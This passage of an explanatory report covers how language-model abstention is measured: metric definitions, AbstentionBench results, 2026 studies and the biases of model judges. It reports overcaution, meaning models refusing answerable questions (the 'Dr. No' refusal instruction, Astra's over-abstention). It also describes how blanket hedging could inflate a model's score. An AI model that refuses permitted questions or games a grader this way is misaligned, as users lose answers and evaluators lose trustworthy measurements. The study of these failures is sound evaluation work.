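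- Abstention recall, D/(G + D), is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.
- Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of these two, or 2D/(2D + A + G).
- The over-abstention rate, A/(C + W + A), is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained. This is the simpler of the two definitions given earlier.
- The harmonic mean of accuracies combines C/(C + W + A), the accuracy on answerable questions, with D/(G + D), the accuracy on unanswerable ones.

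The table applies them to three imaginary models, each given 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions.

| | Bold model | Cautious model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right, wrong, abstained | 35, 12, 3 | 25, 5, 20 | 0, 0, 50 |
| Unanswerable: answered, abstained | 20, 30 | 5, 45 | 0, 50 |
| Abstention precision | 91% | 69% | 50% |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Abstention F1 | 72% | 78% | 67% |
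| Over-abstention rate | 6% | 40% | 100% |
| Harmonic mean of accuracies | 65% | 64% | 0% |

The always-abstaining model has perfect recall, and its F1 is only five points below the bold model's. Its harmonic mean of accuracies is 0 because it answers nothing correctly.

Researchers also define recall in different ways. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as D/(W + G + D), which also counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention. This lowers the bold model's recall to 48% and its F1 to 63%, below the 67% of a model that never answers. Two papers can therefore report an "abstention F1" for the same replies and rank the models differently.

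None of the measures in the table rewards a model for admitting ignorance. Suppose the bold model replaced its 12 wrong answers to answerable questions with "I don't know". Most users would be better off, and its net score would rise by 12 points per hundred questions. But its abstention precision would fall from 91% to 67% and its F1 from 72% to 63%, because those abstentions fall on questions that have answers. Its recall, its harmonic mean of accuracies and its F1 under Wilcox and colleagues' definition would stay the same, the last because wrong answers fall by as much as abstentions rise. These measures test whether a model can recognise flawed questions, so an evaluator still needs an error penalty for questions the model can't answer.

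The harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions exposes indiscriminate refusal. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, asked a small open model multiple-choice questions about images, some of which could not be answered from the image. Adding an instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but cut it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. The ordinary average of the two accuracies rose from 35% to 50%, while the harmonic mean fell from 35.2% to 11.5%. With a similar instruction, a different small model's harmonic mean on mathematics questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

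### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which the TIAR researchers also used, is the broadest test of whether models abstain on the right questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
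| Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no agreed answer |
| Underspecified context | A dog's dose in milligrams per kilogram, without its weight |
| Underspecified intent | A question about local rules that doesn't name the country |

Questions whose answers change over time are hard to label fairly. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two versions of a set of current-affairs questions from different dates, and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between them. A model trained before both dates cannot know which answers changed. If it is asked who holds each of two offices, and its information about both is equally old, it could lose credit for answering one question and for declining to answer the other.

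Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Average recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Results varied much more between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models other teams had built them from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B.

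| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions gained 3 to 5 points of accuracy but lost an average of 24 points of recall. They often invented the missing details of a mathematics problem and then solved it. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so some of the uncertainty never reached the user. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat or fell.

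Not every reasoning model abstains badly. OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 80%, and its recall of 66% was close to GPT-4o's 69%. In the Tülu 3 series of models, reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered average recall by only one or two points. The size of the effect probably depends on the training material and method.

Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise recall because abstention precision was close to 100% on most datasets. But precision depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model with 66% recall and 95% precision on a test with equal numbers of each must have declined about 3.5% of the answerable ones. If only a tenth of a user's questions are unanswerable, the same behaviour gives a precision of about 68%, so nearly a third of the abstentions will be on answerable questions. The over-abstention rate, here about 3.5%, does not change with the mix, so it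 is a better measure to report alongside recall.

### Results from 2026

Newer models still have trouble detecting when the right answer is missing. Wilcox and colleagues wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, all with "I abstain from answering" as an option. Each question has one version that includes the right answer and another that replaces it with a wrong one. A model that simply abstains often will do so on both versions, so the difference in how often it abstains measures whether it detects that the right answer is missing.

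The eight models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, abstained on 0% to 63% of questions when the right answer was available. Removing that answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Two models, OpenAI's Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points), had increases too large to attribute to chance. The other six had an average increase of about 3 points.

Astra abstained on 63% of questions with a right option and 74% of those without one. It would look careful on recall alone, but it was the worst of the eight models on over-abstention. However, a model that has never come across the finding can't tell whether the right option is missing, so abstaining in both cases may be sensible. The published scores imply that when the right option was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong option only about 3% of the time.

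When the right option was missing, however, Astra chose a wrong one about 26% of the time. For many of these questions, it could probably pick out the right answer when it was included. These wrong choices are a clearer fault than the high rate of abstention.

In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which a model answers from memory when the passages it receives don't support an answer. Their method replaces the names in the question and passages with invented ones. If the answer comes from the passages, it should change to match the new names. They ran three rewritten versions of each question and withheld the answer unless at least two agreed with the original. The table compares this method with three alternatives for GPT-5.1.

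| Method | HotpotQA, abstained | FaithEval, abstained | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.1% | 5.1% | 62.6% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 2.0% | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Check for sufficient evidence | 14.3% | 70.7% | 52.1% |
| Invented names | 0.3% | 70.1% | 65.5% |

HotpotQA's passages nearly always contained the answer, so a good method should rarely abstain there. On the FaithEval questions, abstaining was always correct. FEVER mixed claims that the evidence could settle with ones it couldn't. The prompt encouraging abstention raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate on FEVER from 32% to 84%, and accuracy fell because the model declined so many claims it could have judged. Swapping names was much better at separating cases where the model should answer from those where it should abstain, although it still let through 30% of the unsupported answers on FaithEval. It also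 needs several extra model calls and works best on questions about named people, places and organisations.

### Hedges, partial answers and refusals

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* avoids most disputes over grading because a model abstains by choosing an option. When a model replies in free text, an evaluator has to decide whether the reply is an answer or an abstention. SimpleQA's grader looks for a claim that matches or contradicts the reference. The instructions for AbstentionBench's judge, also a language model, define abstention much more broadly, to include replies that express enough uncertainty, answer only part of the question, ask for clarification or correct a false premise. The next table shows the same replies graded under both sets of instructions.

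| Reply | SimpleQA | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|
| The right name, "but I'm not certain" | Correct | Abstention |
| A wrong name, "but I'm not certain" | Incorrect | Abstention |
| One of two names, with doubt about the other | Not attempted | Abstention |
| An old figure, with a warning that it may have changed | Incorrect | Abstention |
| "I can't help with that request" | Not attempted | Abstention |

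A judge might count a weak hedge as an answer. AA-Omniscience would grade some incomplete replies separately, as partial answers.

The broad definition suits AbstentionBench, where the best reply to a flawed question is often an explanation of the flaw. Pointing out that leopards have no wings is a better reply than "I don't know", though both get the same label. On ordinary factual questions, the definition would create a loophole. If o4-mini had added "but I'm not certain" to every answer it gave on SimpleQA, SimpleQA's grader would have given the same grades. Under the broad definition, all of those answers could count as abstentions, and o4-mini's net score would rise from −51 to 0 even though its claims had not changed.

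SimpleQA has the opposite weakness. It penalises a wrong answer with a clear warning that it may be wrong as much as one stated as fact, so warning the user doesn't improve a model's score.

Human fact-checkers have tried scoring the claim and the warning separately. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined several leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions. Its staff scored the answers on "factuality" (accuracy), "transparency" (communication of uncertainty) and "timeliness" (whether the chatbot recognised that its knowledge might be out of date). A false claim with a warning can therefore score low on factuality but high on transparency.

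In the report, several models also omitted a necessary caveat by giving one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. A grader with a single reference answer might have marked such a reply correct, even though it would mislead a reader in another nation. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank similar models, but the separate headings would work for larger tests.

A model that declines on policy grounds to explain how to pick a lock may know how to do it, so its refusal is not evidence about its knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues left out datasets of unsafe requests for this reason, but their judge's instructions still accept a bare refusal as an abstention. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used the same instructions on harmful requests, and the judge labelled every reply from the paper's main model as an abstention. If a benchmark on medicine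 or law included such refusals in its abstention rate, a model with strict safety rules could appear unusually good at recognising what it doesn't know.

### How often model judges are wrong

Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand as full abstentions, partial abstentions or answers, then used half to develop their judge and half to test it. Three annotators discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a label.

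| Judge | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

Llama 3.1 8B was chosen because it was the cheapest and missed the fewest abstentions. Because it was tested on only about 150 replies, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 93%.

Judges with similar agreement rates can make different kinds of error. The figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 9% of real answers as abstentions, and GPT-4o only about 2%. Suppose a model truly abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions. The measured rate would be about 53% with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and about 47% with GPT-4o. That difference is nearly as large as the range of recall, from 64% to 71%, among eight of the ten models in the main comparison. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore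 not comparable, even if the judges agree with people equally often.

The judge's instructions are also flawed because they include a label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge leans towards the label in doubtful cases, models will appear to have better precision and recall than they do. This could explain part of the high precision that led the researchers to focus on recall.

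Judges do better when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference, as on SimpleQA, where Wei and colleagues almost always agreed with the grader. But they had seen its grades before judging them, which tends to produce more agreement than grading independently. HalluHard's judge, which had to check long answers against their sources, agreed with people about as often as AbstentionBench's did. Some disagreement is unavoidable there, because no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree with each other.

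How much damage would a 10% error rate do? If the judge mislabels 10% of abstentions as answers and 10% of answers as abstentions, a true abstention rate r becomes

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.8r

Two models with true rates of 66% and 71% would have measured rates of 62.8% and 66.8%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but their order stays the same. A larger test can make up for the lost statistical precision.

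Errors that depend on a model's writing style are more serious. Suppose the judge misses 5% of abstentions by a model that writes plainly and 15% by one that adds long explanations, and otherwise makes no mistakes. If the plain model actually abstains on 60% of the questions and the wordy one on 64%, their measured rates are 57% and about 54%. This reverses their order, and adding more questions would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

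Grading errors can distort net scores in the same way. If a grader mistook a tenth of Claude Fable 5.1's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience for abstentions, and made no such mistakes with Claude Opus 5.5, Fable's net score would rise by 2.2 points, enough to erase Opus's two-point lead. The 49-point gap in error rate between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini is far too large for grading errors of this size to explain.

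### A shared grading standard

Most of these disputes arise because one label has to cover several facts about a reply. A shared standard could record them separately:

- what the reply claims, and whether the claim is right, wrong or incomplete;
- how much doubt it expresses about that claim;
- why it withholds an answer, if it does: a flaw in the question, a lack of knowledge or a policy;
- whether the question has an answer, and from which sources.

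Evaluators could then calculate any of the measures above from the same records. A specific claim would always count as an answer, so a model could not avoid having its errors counted by hedging, but evaluators could openly reduce the penalty for hedged errors.

Researchers could set the size of that reduction by showing people false answers with and without a warning and checking what they believe afterwards. If a warning halves the share of people who accept a false answer, it would be reasonable to halve the penalty.

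A fixed format for abstentions would remove many grading errors. When Li and colleagues trained models to abstain in unsolvable conversations, a program gave the reward only if the final reply contained the word "Abstain", so no judge was needed. But the format can change the behaviour being measured. Moon's "I abstain" line, for example, made small models abstain far more often. Evaluators can therefore use a fixed format to compare models under that format, but they would still need to grade free text to learn how an assistant normally behaves.

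For free text, the standard should hide the expected label from the judge and require a sample of human labels for every model, since one overall agreement figure can't reveal a bias against one writing style. If the sample shows that the judge misses a share m of a model's abstentions and mislabels a share f of its answers, the evaluator can correct the measured abstention rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

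With the error rates estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, m = 0.17 and f = 0.09, a measured rate of 53% becomes about 60%. The accuracy of this correction is limited by the human sample. With 150 labels per model, the uncertainty would still be several points, so evaluators should report models whose rates differ by less than that as tied.
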